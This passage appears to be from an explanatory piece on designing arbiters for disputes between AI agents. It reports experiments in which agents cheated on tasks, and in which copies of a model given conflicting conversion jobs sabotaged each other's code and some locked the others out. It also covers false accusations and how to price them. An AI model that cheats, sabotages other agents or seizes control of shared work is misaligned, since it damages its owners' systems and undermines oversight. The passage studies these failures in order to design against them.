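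When the record is incomplete, an independent arbiter can examine the evidence. An AI arbiter may do this well if it can inspect the work itself, as the reviewer in Vaid's experiments did when it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Testimony is less reliable. Anthropic tested agents that depended on four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5's decision accuracy stayed near 85%, but the Sonnet models' fell to 62%. The arbiter should also judge without knowing each agent's model or company, given how much a label changed Claude's generosity.

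Some disputes between agents need a person to resolve them because the agents' instructions cause the conflict. Anthropic gave three copies of a model the same piece of software and told each to convert it to a different programming language, without mentioning the others. The agents assumed the others were obstructing them and began to sabotage each other's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, in some cases only after one agent had locked out the rest. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the runs that ended in a truce, agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for human help. Apologies could end the sabotage, but the people who had issued the instructions still had to choose the language.

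The rules also need a default for cases that nobody can resolve. A sensible default is that neither agent owes anything, both resume cooperation, and the system counts unexplained failures for each owner. An agent whose partners suffer far more of these failures than usual can then lose the benefit of the doubt.

Finally, the designer should test the arbiter with staged disputes whose true cause is known, including false accusations. Suppose a successful claim earns 2 points and the arbiter wrongly upholds one false claim in five. False claims then earn 0.4 points on average, but charging a fee of more than 0.5 points for each rejected claim makes them unprofitable. Honest victims will sometimes be charged too. If the arbiter wrongly rejects one honest claim in ten and the fee is just over 0.5 points, an honest claim still earns about 1.75 points on average.
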